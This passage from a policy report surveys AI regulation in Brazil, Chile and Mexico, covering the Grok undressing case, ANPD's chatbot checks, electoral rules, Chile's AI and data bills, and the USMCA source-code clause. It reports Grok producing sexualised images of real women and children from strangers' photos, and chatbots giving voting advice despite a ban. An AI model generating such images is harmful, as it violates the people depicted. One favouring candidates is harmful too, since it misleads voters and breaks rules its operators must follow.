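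The threat of blocking an app has limits, though, because people can still use the model through its API or any open weights. X's concessions were also narrow, since it had to obey particular orders but the court did not ask it to change how its systems worked.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok, the chatbot built into X, is made by xAI, another of Musk's companies. Around the start of 2026, users found that they could ask it to undress people in photographs that others had posted. According to a Brazilian government technical note, the consumer group Idec complained to ANPD that Grok edited strangers' photos without effective checks on consent, age or purpose, and so produced sexual images of real women and children.

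On 20 January 2026 three bodies sent X a joint recommendation: the Federal Public Prosecutor's Office (MPF), the National Consumer Secretariat (Senacon) and ANPD. MPF, Senacon and ANPD asked the company to:

- stop Grok immediately from generating sexualised images, video or audio of children, or of identifiable adults without their permission;
- set up procedures within 30 days to find and delete such material already on X;
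- enforce its own rules against non-consensual nudity and child exploitation, suspend offenders and report monthly;
- give people an effective way to complain when someone misuses their data;
- write a data protection impact report on Grok's image editing.

X had until 27 January to confirm the first measure and agree to the rest. The recommendation was not binding, but it warned of sanctions under the LGPD, the consumer code and Article 12 of the Marco Civil. X had reason to take the warning about Article 12 seriously because it had been offline in Brazil for more than five weeks in 2024.

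The three bodies also argued that Article 19 of the Marco Civil, which generally protects platforms from liability for what users post until a court orders its removal, probably did not protect X. They reasoned that X is a co-author because its tool makes the image, even though the user writes the request. In any case, the Supreme Court had partly struck down Article 19 in 2025 and given platforms a duty of care to prevent the mass circulation of content involving serious crimes, including those against women and children. IAPP's *The Grok case in Brazil* also raises the question of whether synthetic images of a real person count as biometric data, which would make them subject to the LGPD's stricter rules for sensitive data.

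X said it had acted, but ANPD's staff tested Grok and still obtained prohibited images. On 11 February the authorities rejected X's response because it included no technical evidence that the fixes worked. ANPD and Senacon issued binding orders covering every version of Grok and gave X five working days to supply the documents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026). The MPF demanded monthly figures on deleted posts and suspended accounts.

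It is hard to tell how much Brazil contributed to the changes at X and xAI. X claimed to have deleted thousands of posts. But Firstpost reported that xAI had already announced limits on image editing before the January recommendation, that Indonesia had blocked Grok entirely, and that Britain and France were keeping up their own pressure. Brazil's clearest contribution was to check the company's claims and reject them. ANPD's inspection of Grok was still open in August 2026.

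### New duties for chatbots

The Grok case led to broader supervision. On 20 May 2026 the government issued two decrees on the duties of internet companies. One, Decree 12.976, bans the use of AI to create or alter intimate images or audio of another person. Both decrees make ANPD responsible for enforcement.

In August ANPD began to check how well prepared the main AI companies were. The plan in ANPD's *Nota Informativa nº 4/2026* (2026) covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, Copilot and Perplexity, and omits Grok because of the separate inspection. In the draft letter, ANPD asks the companies whether their products can generate intimate content of other people. Companies that answer no must describe the filters that prevent this, and those that answer yes must explain how and when they will stop it. They had ten working days to reply in Portuguese, preferably with a yes or no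 and a short justification. If a company does not reply, ANPD can refer it to the agency's sanctions department. ANPD planned to finish the check by November.

ANPD has trouble reaching some foreign AI companies. Its list of companies gives Brazilian taxpayer numbers for Google, Meta and Microsoft but none for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or Perplexity. When ANPD can't find an address in Brazil, it writes by email, and if that fails it publishes a notice. It has also questioned Apple and Google about their app stores, partly to get contact details for the makers of smaller image apps. The stores could also help with enforcement, since both companies have Brazilian subsidiaries and can remove the app of a developer that does not reply.

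The Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent, in force since March 2026, gives ANPD another basis for action. If minors are likely to use a product, the company must design it to reduce risks such as sexual exploitation. Fines can reach 10 per cent of a group's Brazilian revenue, up to R$50 million per violation, and a court can suspend or ban a service. The January recommendation cited the statute against Grok before the law took effect, and ANPD's plan for the chatbots lists it among the agency's powers. The agency applies the statute more directly to social media. ANPD's *Nota Informativa nº 3/2026* (2026) describes a parallel check of eleven platform companies against the statute's requirements.

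In late November, ANPD, the Justice Ministry and the Federal Police were checking platforms' safeguards against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse as reports of exploitation rose, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026).

### Chatbots in the 2026 election

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which organises elections and writes detailed rules for them, updated its rules on AI on 2 March 2026 for the October vote. O Popular's *Eleições 2026 terão novas regras para uso de inteligência artificial* (2026) reported that campaigns and users could not publish new AI-made content showing a candidate's image or voice in the days close to voting. The court also expressly banned sexual deepfakes.

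One rule was aimed at the chatbots themselves, which may not rank, recommend or favour candidates, or give opinions on them. *Boca de IA*, a study by the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio, tested compliance by asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok, Perplexity and Claude which candidate was best and whom to vote for. It also looked at the sources they cited and whether they invented facts. Anyone with a browser can repeat such a test, so the court does not have to rely on what the developers tell it.

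The rule's main weakness was enforcement. In April The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, found chatbots still giving voting advice. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is "trained not to favour candidates", and Google said that Gemini's answers depend on what users ask. The rule sets no specific penalty, probably because the Elections Law lets the TSE issue instructions but not create new sanctions. Diogo Rais, an electoral lawyer, told AFP that the court could impose a daily fine but that companies could challenge the amount.

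The court got more from requiring compliance plans with measures, indicators and deadlines. TSE (2026) specified in July who had to file. OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), dated 16 August, runs to more than 70 pages and covers ChatGPT. X Brasil's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) covers the social network and Grok. It identifies twelve risks to the election and rates two of them high before safeguards: intimidation of voters or candidates, and synthetic media such as deepfakes. After safeguards, X rates every risk low or negligible. For Grok, the safeguards include filtering the training data, refusing some requests and red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

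The plans put OpenAI's and X's election safeguards in writing, much as Meta's 2024 plan did for its use of personal data. But the plans are self-assessments, so the reliability of X's low scores depends on its own judgement of its controls. The court also requires a plan before it accredits companies that sell election advertising, but this puts little pressure on X, which bans political advertising in Brazil.

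### ANPD's sandbox and its capacity

ANPD also runs a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test AI products under its supervision. It chose three firms, and the first cycle began on 18 March 2026. Metatext works on the security of AI agents, Synapse AI on real-time railway management and Prevvine on a medical assistant built on customised language models.

ANPD's first report, in July, found that the firms needed better communication with the University of São Paulo's AI centre, which supports the project. It also described how they were reducing risk. Metatext uses synthetic data, Synapse replaces identifying details with codes and Prevvine involves doctors in its tests. The sandbox runs until December, according to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). The sandbox may teach ANPD how AI products handle personal data, but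 it offers little practice in supervising frontier AI companies because none of the firms trains frontier models.

The law firm TozziniFreire also describes rules from other regulators that affect foreign models indirectly. Since August, the Federal Council of Medicine has barred AI systems from telling patients their diagnosis directly and left the final decision to doctors. A hospital that buys access to an American model must configure its product to comply, but the developer has no new duty.

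ANPD's powers have grown faster than its experience. It became a full regulatory agency in September 2025, and Congress confirmed the change in February 2026 (ANPD, *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado*, 2026). The reform created 200 specialist posts to be filled by public examination. In the same period ANPD took on the child protection statute and the May decrees. Of the four officials who signed the technical note on the seven chatbots, one was on loan from another body and another was a temporary employee. ANPD drew on work by the Justice Ministry and Derechos Digitales, a digital rights group, for the list of suspicious image apps.

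ANPD can impose serious penalties, however. In August 2026 it fined TikTok R$153.7 million for failing to protect children's data, and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, agreed to a plan to correct the problems (ANPD, 2026). The fine equals more than eight years of the daily fine ANPD had threatened against Meta. The same month, ANPD ordered the chat platform Discord to switch off live streaming in Brazil within three working days (Correio do Povo, *ANPD determina que Discord suspenda transmissões ao vivo no Brasil*, 2026). Pablo Ortellado, a public policy professor at the University of São Paulo, called the Discord decision important but thought it too early to judge ANPD in its new role (Dall'Agnol, *‘Xerife das redes’, ANPD estreia novo marco de regulação das plataformas*, 2026).

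ANPD can therefore fine a company, read its documents and test a chatbot from the outside. Examining a frontier model's dangerous abilities would take a different kind of staff, with expertise in fields such as cybersecurity and biology.

### What existing law has not reached

Meta changed whose data it trained on, X had to deal with the images Grok produced, and OpenAI explained how ChatGPT handles election questions. None of them had to show a Brazilian authority whether its model could help someone attack a power grid or evade human control. Meta's case came closest to regulating training, but leaving out Brazilian photos would barely change a model's hacking ability.

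This is partly because of what triggers each law. The LGPD applies when a company processes personal data, and the electoral rules when content affects a campaign. The consumer code is broader. Its Article 10 bans the sale of products that the supplier knows or should know are highly dangerous, and the three authorities relied on it against Grok. A prosecutor could try the same argument against a model that gave usable instructions for a biological weapon.

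Proving that a model gives an amateur real help with a weapon would be difficult. Investigators would need specialists, secure facilities and probably the developer's cooperation, whereas ANPD needed only an account and some prompts to show that Grok made sexual images. ANPD's letter to the chatbot companies reflects this difference. In it, the agency describes a duty to prevent "systemic risks", a term that could be read broadly, but asks only about intimate images.

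### The companies' and civil liberties objections

X Brasil argues that it is separate from the American companies that run X and Grok, and has no technical or legal means to change either product. That may be true of its engineers, but it is not a strong defence for the group, because the Marco Civil applies to foreign companies that serve Brazilians. The Supreme Court dealt with the same corporate structure in 2024, when it blocked X until its American operator complied.

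Companies have a better argument about the source of the rules. Congress passed the LGPD, the Marco Civil and the child protection statute, but the May decrees came from the president and the chatbot rule from a court. In Brazil a decree can only fill in the details of a law. A developer could also argue that some duties in Decree 12.976 apply to companies that carry other people's content, not to chatbots, which generate their own. Marcos Jorge, an electoral lawyer quoted in Correio Braziliense (2025), praised the TSE's work but wanted Congress to pass a specific law. Until it does, courts may have to settle how far the newer rules extend.

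Costa (2026) reported in *Setor de tecnologia teme esvaziamento da ANPD na regulação das big techs* that technology firms also fear the Justice Ministry will take over part of ANPD's role in regulating platforms. In the Grok case, three authorities worked from one set of demands, which spared X from conflicting orders, but nothing obliges them to do so in future cases.

Civil liberties objections centre on speech. The 2024 block of X cut off millions of people who had done nothing wrong, and Moraes threatened to fine anyone who used a virtual private network to get around it R$50,000 a day. Defenders of the block reply that X had ignored repeated orders and that smaller fines had failed. Even so, the block was broad. ANPD's order to Discord shut down only streaming, though Discord needs the agency's permission to turn it back on.

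A different worry about the chatbot rule is that a developer unsure where neutral information ends and favouritism begins may program its model to avoid politics altogether, so a voter who asks about a candidate's health policy gets no answer. X's plan lists excessive enforcement of content rules and politically motivated government requests among its risks. The rule itself bans recommendations but allows factual answers. Artigo 19 (2026), the Brazilian branch of a free-speech organisation, counts the chatbot rule and new due process obligations for platforms among the improvements in the 2026 rules, although it has reservations about other parts of the package.

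## Chile's strategy and AI bill

Chile, like Brazil, started with a bill modelled on the EU's AI Act. The government that took office in March 2026 wants to replace it with a law that would require much less of companies. Congress has also postponed the new data protection law, which would give Chile a regulator comparable to Brazil's ANPD. Chile ranks first in the region's AI index, but it has fewer legal means than Brazil of influencing a frontier developer.

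### The national policy

Chile's Science Ministry published the country's first AI policy in October 2021, under President Sebastián Piñera. It set goals for the decade in three areas: the conditions AI depends on, such as talent and connectivity; its development and adoption; and ethics, regulation and social effects. The policy could direct ministries but not bind foreign companies. It came out a year before ChatGPT and treated AI mainly as something Chileans should learn to build and use.

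UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI a month later. It then designed a readiness assessment that governments use to compare their laws, institutions, research, economy and infrastructure with the recommendation. Chile was among the first countries to complete one, in 2023, and that year it also hosted the meeting that produced the Santiago Declaration on AI. Chile's assessment recommended updating the country's 1999 data protection law and strengthening its cybersecurity rules, institutions and training. Congress had been debating a new data law since 2017, so the assessment supported a reform already under way.

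President Gabriel Boric's government updated the policy in May 2024 and renamed its third heading "governance and ethics". *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025), slides from the Santiago Chamber of Commerce (CCS), counts 177 initiatives across 14 ministries in the action plan. The policy also supports work such as Latam-GPT, the public language model. Like the first version, it leaves any duties for developers to legislation. The government sent Congress an AI bill at the same time.

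### The 2024 bill

The bill (Boletín 16821-19) was filed on 7 May 2024. *Mensaje de S.E. el Presidente de la República* (Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia, 2024) gives the bill's definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that infer predictions, content, recommendations or decisions from the information they receive. The definition includes both frontier models and credit-scoring programs.

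The bill sorts systems into four levels of risk:

- Unacceptable: the bill bans these systems. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026) lists social scoring, manipulation of behaviour that causes harm, and live remote biometric recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions.
- High: these include systems used in education, employment, health and public order. Their operators must manage risks, keep technical documentation and ensure human oversight.
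- Limited: these systems interact with people and might mislead them, so users must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI.
- No evident risk: the bill adds no duties.

Companies would classify their own systems and would not need approval before launch. According to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024), a technical advisory council would define which uses belong at each risk level, and the future data protection agency would impose penalties. Having one agency enforce both data protection and AI rules saves money, but nobody can enforce the AI rules until that agency exists.

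Fines for the worst violations can reach 20,000 UTM, a tax unit that Chile adjusts for inflation. That was about US$1.4 million in December 2026, less than a sixth of the maximum in Brazil's bill and a negligible expense for a frontier developer.

CNN Chile's summary of the bill, based on the Senate's explanation, mentions companies domiciled in Chile. The 2024 text also covered providers abroad if people in Chile used their systems' output. Without that clause, the law would not cover a developer that served Chileans from California through an app or an API and had no Chilean subsidiary.

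The bill has no separate chapter on general-purpose models. It sets no computing threshold, has no category of systemic risk and does not require developers to test for dangerous abilities. ChatGPT used as an ordinary chatbot would probably count as limited risk, and the main requirement would be to make clear that it is AI. The duty to report serious incidents to the agency comes closest to a frontier safety rule, but it applies after the harm.

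A Chilean company that built a tool on an American model to rank university applicants would have to document the tool, manage its risks and have people supervise it, because education is a high-risk field. Chile's bill, unlike Brazil's, would not require the model's developer to cooperate, so the company would have to rely on its contract for any help.

### From Boric's bill to Kast's

Deputies had already introduced an AI bill, Boletín 15869-19, in 2023. They named the European regulation as its basis in the text (Diario Constitucional 2024). Aisén Etcheverry (2024), then science minister, reported in a presentation that the deputies heard about 100 experts on the bill over eight months, and that a Senate working group involved more than 100 specialists. The government drew on both when it wrote its own bill.

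The Chamber of Deputies consulted the Supreme Court, as the Constitution requires when a bill affects the courts' powers. The Court replied in June 2024 with Poder Judicial de Chile's *Informe de proyecto de ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"*. The deputies merged the two bills, and the Chamber approved the combined bill in October 2025. According to CADE Project's *Chile's Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate*, the bill aims to protect fundamental rights, promote innovation and keep AI development ethical.

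José Antonio Kast became president on 11 March 2026, while the bill was in the Senate. His science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the bill "incongruous" and said it rested on a European model of preventing risks and banning uses, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). She preferred the approach of the United States and Singapore, which she thought encouraged investment. At the end of August the government promised a complete replacement text within days.

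It took more than three months, partly because of disagreements within the government. Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reported technical, legal and fiscal objections from the president's advisers, the Finance Ministry and the ministry that handles relations with Congress. Lincolao's draft offered technology companies accelerated depreciation of 100 per cent, which would let them deduct the whole cost of an investment from taxable profit at once instead of over several years. T13's *Diferencias de Lincolao con Hacienda por la ley de IA* (2026) reported that the Finance Ministry had rejected the idea. Such a benefit could give Chile some leverage, but only if companies had to give something in return, such as information about their models.

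In early November, the Senate's committee on future challenges voted unanimously in favour of legislating and sent Boric's text to the full Senate. Its five members, from left and right, agreed only that Chile should have a law, and they left the text open to amendments until 4 December.

The government filed its replacement that day. Olmos and Rivera (2026) report in *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* that it proposes an "enabling" framework law under which companies can develop and use AI without prior authorisation. It focuses mainly on the state and leaves penalties to general and sectoral laws. Lincolao said it enshrines the freedom to innovate. Boric's bill did not require prior authorisation either, so the larger change is the loss of a dedicated system of fines.

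Senators still have to vote on the bill's details. The Constitution allows only amendments directly related to a bill's central ideas, so opponents could argue that a text without the risk-based system is a different bill. If the Senate adopts that text, it goes back to the Chamber of Deputies, whose members took office in March 2026 and did not vote on the original. If the deputies reject the changes, a joint committee will look for a compromise.

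Boric's bill, as filed, would have let developers copy published works for statistical analysis without paying or asking the owners, whereas Brazil's bill would give owners a right to payment. Kast's finance minister, Jorge Quiroz, then promised to include a third version of an article on AI and intellectual property in a large economic reform, but members of the Senate's finance committee doubted that it belonged there, according to El Mostrador's *La tercera vida de artículo sobre IA* (2026). The December text leaves both copyright and tax incentives for later debate.

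The Chamber has moved faster on deepfakes. In July 2026 it gave initial approval, with 128 votes in favour, to a separate bill that creates a right to "digital integrity" and places duties on platforms and content creators (Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA*, 2026). The bill could cover X as a social network, but whether it would cover Grok as an image generator depends on how the final text defines a platform. Brazil's decrees on internet companies raise the same problem.

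### Whether a small market should wait

Lincolao argues that Chile should allow development, testing and experimentation at every level, because a country that only watches is "a passenger". In Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026), she also calls the choice between innovation and safety a false one. That argument supports her less than it seems to, because if safety rules need not hold back innovation, protecting innovation is not a reason to remove them.

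A related argument is that small countries should not regulate before the countries that supply their AI, and it is often made. A developer that faced special Chilean requirements could delay or withhold a product there and lose little. Chilean companies would then have worse tools than their competitors abroad, and the developer would have no reason to change the model. Meta withheld AI features even from Brazil for a time in 2024, and Chile, with less than a tenth of Brazil's population, would have less power to bring a company back.

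The argument is strong against requirements found nowhere else but weaker against Boric's bill, which borrows mostly from EU rules that the largest developers have to follow anyway. However, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the EU's high-risk rules, so a country that copies them too quickly could end up applying them before the EU does. On frontier models, Chile would be behind, because the bill does not require the catastrophic-risk plans that large developers already have to publish under California's SB 53.

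As in Brazil, most of the bill's costs would fall on local banks, employers, schools and clinics. Chile's size matters less here, because these organisations cannot leave the market and they make the decisions that affect people. Critics of the government's change of direction focus on this point. Experts quoted in *La Tercera* warned that it would be difficult to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected (Corvalán, *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno*, 2026). A column in *El Mostrador*, *Chile y OpenAI ante el desafío de regular la inteligencia artificial* (2026), argues that Chile has rules on administration, data and cybersecurity but no common duty to evaluate and audit high-risk systems, or to disclose when one influences a public decision.

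Doubts about Boric's bill extend beyond the government. In *Ley de inteligencia artificial*, Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara (2025), two law professors and a mathematician at the Catholic University, criticise tensions and limitations in its design. In *Ley de IA en Chile*, Gandolfi (2026) wants the debate to move beyond whether to speed up or restrict the technology, and to ask which rules would protect people while helping Chile build its own capabilities. Neither version of the bill gives a regulator the staff or access needed to examine a frontier model.

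### The postponed data protection law

If the December text passes, foreign developers will answer mainly to laws not written for AI. The most important is Law 21.719 on personal data, published in December 2024 and due to take effect on 1 December 2026. It creates the data protection agency and applies to companies abroad that offer goods or services to people in Chile or monitor their behaviour. Foreign companies not domiciled in Chile must also keep a working contact address for users and the agency, which would spare Chile some of the trouble ANPD has had in reaching AI companies.

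The law would apply to a frontier developer that trained its model on Chileans' posts or stored their conversations. The developer would need a legal basis for each use, and would have to let people object to certain automated decisions and assess high-risk processing in advance. The highest ordinary fine is again 20,000 UTM, but a larger company that repeats a serious violation can be fined up to 4 per cent of its annual revenue. Refusing to comply could therefore cost such a company far more than the fixed maximum fine in the AI bill.

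None of this applies yet. The government asked for another year to give companies and public bodies more time to adapt and the agency more time to write its rules. When the Senate's constitution committee first approved the delay in October, former senator Felipe Harboe suggested phasing in the law instead and keeping its main obligations in force (Senado de Chile, *Protección de datos personales*, 2026). Congress settled on a shorter delay, to 15 October 2027 (24 Horas, *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen*, 2026). The Chamber completed the bill in mid-November, and the government had good reason to publish it before 1 December, having requested the delay itself.

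El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) reported that the bill also provides for appointing the agency's council early, and that the government expects the agency to set its criteria for applying the law before October 2027. Under the government's proposal, the council grows from three members to five, and each needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. That requires agreement between government and opposition, so a dispute over nominees could use up much of the extra time. A column in El Mostrador, *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026), argues that the delay makes sense only if the government uses it to appoint the council, set up the agency and publish guidance on time.

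Until then the 1999 law applies. No specialised regulator enforces it, so people must usually go to court themselves, and most of its fines do not exceed 10 UTM, or about US$700. The consumer agency, Sernac, can act on personal data in dealings between companies and customers, but it cannot suspend a company's data processing during an investigation, as ANPD did with Meta. For now, the new law's influence on foreign developers is indirect. Chilean banks and retailers signing contracts that will run beyond October 2027 have reason to ask where their AI supplier stores data and whether it trains on that data.

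### The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement

Chile also has an international commitment on AI under the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), which binds governments, not developers. The agreement also covers matters such as electronic invoices, digital identity and data flows. Chile signed it with New Zealand and Singapore in June 2020, and it entered into force for Chile in November 2021. South Korea joined in 2024.

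In Article 8.2, the parties recognise the importance of ethical and governance frameworks for the "trusted, safe and responsible" use of AI, and the benefits of aligning them internationally so that companies can use AI across borders. They promise to "endeavour to promote" such frameworks and to try to take account of recognised principles, including transparency, fairness, explainability and human-centred values, when adopting them. The article does not require a law, a regulator or a test of any model. Each promise is only to try, so another party would find it very hard to show that Chile had broken one.

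Both versions of the AI bill are compatible with DEPA's article on AI, and the members' policies differ just as widely. Singapore relies largely on voluntary frameworks, which Lincolao admires, while South Korea has had a binding AI law in force since January 2026. The agreement may be more useful to Chile for technical cooperation than as a reason to choose either model. Singapore has a public AI safety institute that tests models, and DEPA gives Chile a standing channel for requesting its methods and results.

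## Mexico's AI policy and its trade commitments

Mexico has accepted a stricter trade rule than Chile, whose digital trade agreement commits it only to try to promote responsible AI. The digital trade chapter of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since July 2020, limits what Mexico may demand from software companies, and the United States can enforce this limit. Mexico has not yet tested the limit against a frontier developer because it has no general AI law and plans to start discussing one only in 2027.

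### From the 2018 strategy to the digital agency

In March 2018 the government of Enrique Peña Nieto presented the first national AI strategy in Latin America, drawing on a study that the British embassy had commissioned. The plan was to create an AI subcommittee within the government, find out how ministries and industry used the technology, consult the public and keep the work going under the next president, but the strategy contained no requirements or requests for companies.

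Peña Nieto had about nine months left in office. His successor, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, did not take up the strategy, and the digital strategy he published in 2021 concentrated on internet access and the government's own systems. A coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups wrote a national AI agenda in 2020, and an alliance convened in the Senate wrote another in 2024, but neither bound the executive. Mexico now ranks eighth in the regional AI index, although it has the region's second-largest economy.

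Claudia Sheinbaum became president in October 2024 and created the Digital Transformation and Telecommunications Agency, which has the rank of a ministry. It puts government procedures online, builds public software and is in charge of a planned public supercomputer. *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), maintained by the trade compliance association ICPA, reports that in October 2025 Mexico replaced its autonomous telecommunications regulator with a commission inside the agency. Congress had already abolished the autonomous data protection institute and moved its powers to the anti-corruption ministry in March 2025.

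Mexico has no counterpart to Brazil's ANPD. The bodies that could write to a frontier developer all answer to the president. They can move quickly if she wants them to, but a company can more easily portray their orders as political.

### A constitutional amendment and a pile of bills

Mexico's Congress can pass a "general" law, which divides responsibilities between federal, state and municipal authorities, only if Article 73 of the Constitution expressly gives it power over the subject. Article 73 does not list AI. A special Senate commission wants to add it, and to amend Article 3, on education and science, before Congress passes a law. El Economista's *México regula la inteligencia artificial por sectores mientras aplaza la ley general* (2026) traces the plan to a working document of July 2025, which estimates that Congress would then have to adjust 17 existing laws and regulations. In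 *IA, Constitución y jurisprudencia en México*, Flores Alcántara (2026) also argues that Mexico should regulate AI but take care over the constitutional route.

An amendment needs two-thirds of the legislators present in each chamber and a majority of the state legislatures. Sheinbaum's coalition has had about that many votes since 2024, so it could pass one if its parties agreed on the text. On 21 April 2026 the commission said it was ready to present a bill, and on 30 April it announced that a national AI plan would accompany the bill. The legislative session ended that week without the bill reaching the floor.

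Individual legislators have not waited. They have filed at least four general AI bills since April 2025:

- Deputy Gabriela Jiménez and colleagues proposed a federal law on "ethical, sovereign and inclusive" AI in April 2025 (Cámara de Diputados' *Anexo II-1-2* (2025)).
- Deputy Óscar Bautista Villegas of the Green Party proposed a general law on ethical and technological development that September (Cámara de Diputados' *Anexo II-3-1* (2025)).
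- Senator Guerra Mena (2025) proposed a general law on the use and control of AI in the public and private sectors in December.
- Senator Karina Ruiz Ruiz of Morena, the governing party, proposed a national law and a National AI Agency on 11 February 2026.

Two more deputies, Patricia Mercado and Mariana Benítez, were drafting another bill in November 2026. That month the Mexican Academy of Communication reported that it had made 58 proposals on a Senate text after a review by 12 academics (Quadratín's *Presenta AMDC ante Senado 58 propuestas para ley de IA*, 2026). Some proposals go well beyond the European model. According to El Cronista's *Adiós inteligencia artificial*, one would protect mental privacy and freedom of thought against AI or brain technology ("neurorights") and ban systems whose foreseeable effect is serious harm to women or girls.

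The two designs that El Economista describes in most detail would do little about frontier models. The commission's draft has four risk levels. It would ban cognitive manipulation and social scoring, impose stricter controls on high-risk systems, require transparency for limited-risk ones and leave the rest to ordinary law. The levels depend on what a system is for, so general-purpose models have no obvious place in the draft, just as they have none in Chile's 2024 bill.

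Ruiz Ruiz's bill, which is still in committee, leaves more to the agency it would create. The agency would classify systems and set the criteria for assessing their impact, so it could add a category for frontier models without going back to Congress. Article 43 makes fines proportional to the effects of the violation and the benefit obtained. Unlike fines with a fixed ceiling, these could grow with a developer's Mexican revenue, but they would be harder to collect from a company with no office in Mexico.

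### What applies now, and the forums planned for 2027

In the meantime, Mexico has regulated AI through narrower reforms. Federal law covers the cloning of performers' voices and images, and the algorithms that delivery and transport apps use to manage their workers.

On 14 October 2026 the government also issued a decree to protect minors on digital platforms, which ICPA summarises. Platforms must verify users' ages with more than self-declaration, remove prohibited content immediately, set privacy to the most protective level by default and assess their risks periodically. They had 30 days to report what they had done. The decree has no penalties, and the president's legal adviser, Luisa María Alcalde, called it binding but "not punitive". Sheinbaum said she would seek a law with sanctions if platforms did not comply.

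The decree defines a platform as an intermediary through which users interact or share content with one another. Meta and X fit that definition, but ChatGPT used as a private assistant probably does not, because the user exchanges messages only with the model.

On 30 November Senator Yeidckol Polevnsky said that AI regulation was on the Senate's agenda (El Economista, *Regulación de IA está en la agenda del Senado*, 2026). Three days later Sheinbaum called regulation "indispensable" and announced forums with specialists and legislators for 2027 (Gutierrez, *Sheinbaum considera indispensable regular la inteligencia artificial en México*, 2026). She said regulation should cover superintelligence (Periódico Zócalo, *‘Es indispensable regular la IA’*, 2026) and acknowledged disagreement over whether people could lose control of AI (Periódico Zócalo, *Aplaza Sheinbaum a 2027 foros para regular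 la inteligencia artificial en México*, 2026). Debates in Brazil and Chile have centred on rights, copyright and investment, with little discussion of loss of control.

Sheinbaum also said that OpenAI had visited about a week earlier and had given her its view on regulation when she asked. Castillo Vázquez (2026), in *México no puede quedarse atrás en la regulación de la IA*, quotes her describing OpenAI as a company with open software, but it keeps the weights of its strongest models secret. The mistake matters a little, because a government that thinks it can already inspect a model has less reason to ask for information about it. She listed education, business, public services and data centres as the subjects for the forums.

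Mexico elects a new Chamber of Deputies in June 2027, so the forums will coincide with the campaign, and the deputies who attend them may have left office before a bill reaches a vote.

### The source-code clause

Any law that comes out of the forums has to comply with Chapter 19 of USMCA. Article 19.16 bars each of the three countries from requiring a company from another to hand over, or give access to, its software's source code as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using that software (official text in International Trade Administration, *Digital Trade*, 2023). The same protection covers "an algorithm expressed in that source code". Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, and companies usually keep it secret.

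Under the exception in the second paragraph, a regulator or court may order a company to preserve source code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding, provided there are safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. A footnote adds that the code does not lose its trade secret status through this disclosure.

The article has no public-policy exception of its own, unlike the chapter's rule on data transfers, which allows restrictions necessary for a legitimate public objective. Mexico would have to rely on the agreement's essential security clause or its general exceptions, which cover, for example, measures necessary to protect public morals or human life. A government would struggle to show that demanding code was necessary if test results would have served the same purpose.

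A developer cannot sue Mexico under Chapter 19. It has to persuade its own government to pursue the case, first through consultations and then before a panel. If Mexico lost and did not change its law, the United States could withdraw trade benefits. That threat is serious because Mexico sends about four-fifths of its exports to the United States.

The trans-Pacific agreement (CPTPP), which binds Mexico, Chile and Peru, has a similar clause in Article 14.17. The clause covers only mass-market software, excludes software for critical infrastructure and does not mention algorithms, but it has no explicit exception for investigations. The CPTPP matters much less than USMCA for frontier models because the United States is not a member, so OpenAI and Anthropic cannot rely on it as American companies.

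### What Mexico could demand from a developer in California

Suppose Mexico passed a law with five conditions that a developer must meet before selling access to a frontier model, and a company in California objected under Article 19.16. The table gives the likely result for each condition.

| Condition of sale | Compatible with Article 19.16? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | It is a policy document and contains no code |
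| Submit the results of safety tests | Yes | Results describe how the model behaved |
| Let a Mexican regulator test the model through an API | Yes | The regulator sends requests and reads the answers |
| Hand over the model's weights | Unclear | The chapter does not mention weights |
| Hand over the code used to train the model | No | It is source code |

Requiring the company to publish a safety framework would add almost no burden, because California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish one. Mexico would have to impose the same duty on every developer, since Article 19.4 of the USMCA bars it from treating American digital products worse than similar ones from elsewhere. Requiring test results would be nearly as safe from a trade challenge. A dispute could arise if Mexico asked for so much detail about the training method that the company could claim it was being made to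 disclose an algorithm, though Article 19.16 protects algorithms only as expressed in source code.

Weights are harder to classify. Mexico could argue that they are not source code in any ordinary sense, because they are numbers that no programmer wrote. The United States could reply that the weights determine what a model does far more than the short program that runs them, and that a usable copy of the model needs that program as well. A panel could reasonably decide either way.

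Gaining access to model weights might not help Mexico much. Its regulators would need specialists and a lot of computing power to learn anything from the weights that they could not learn through an API. They would also have to protect the weights from theft. Hackers took about six terabytes of data from Mexico's defence ministry in 2022, which raises doubts about whether regulators could keep the weights secure.

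Once something has gone wrong, a Mexican regulator could order the developer to produce the relevant code for that investigation, for example if a bank's assistant built on the California model started to reveal customers' account details. It is less clear what counts as a "specific" examination before any harm has occurred. Inspecting one model because of a worrying test result might qualify, but a rule that every model must pass a code inspection before launch looks much more like the condition of sale that the article forbids. The exception also refers to making code available to the regulator, so Mexico could not assume that it may share the code with a university laboratory that has better engineers.

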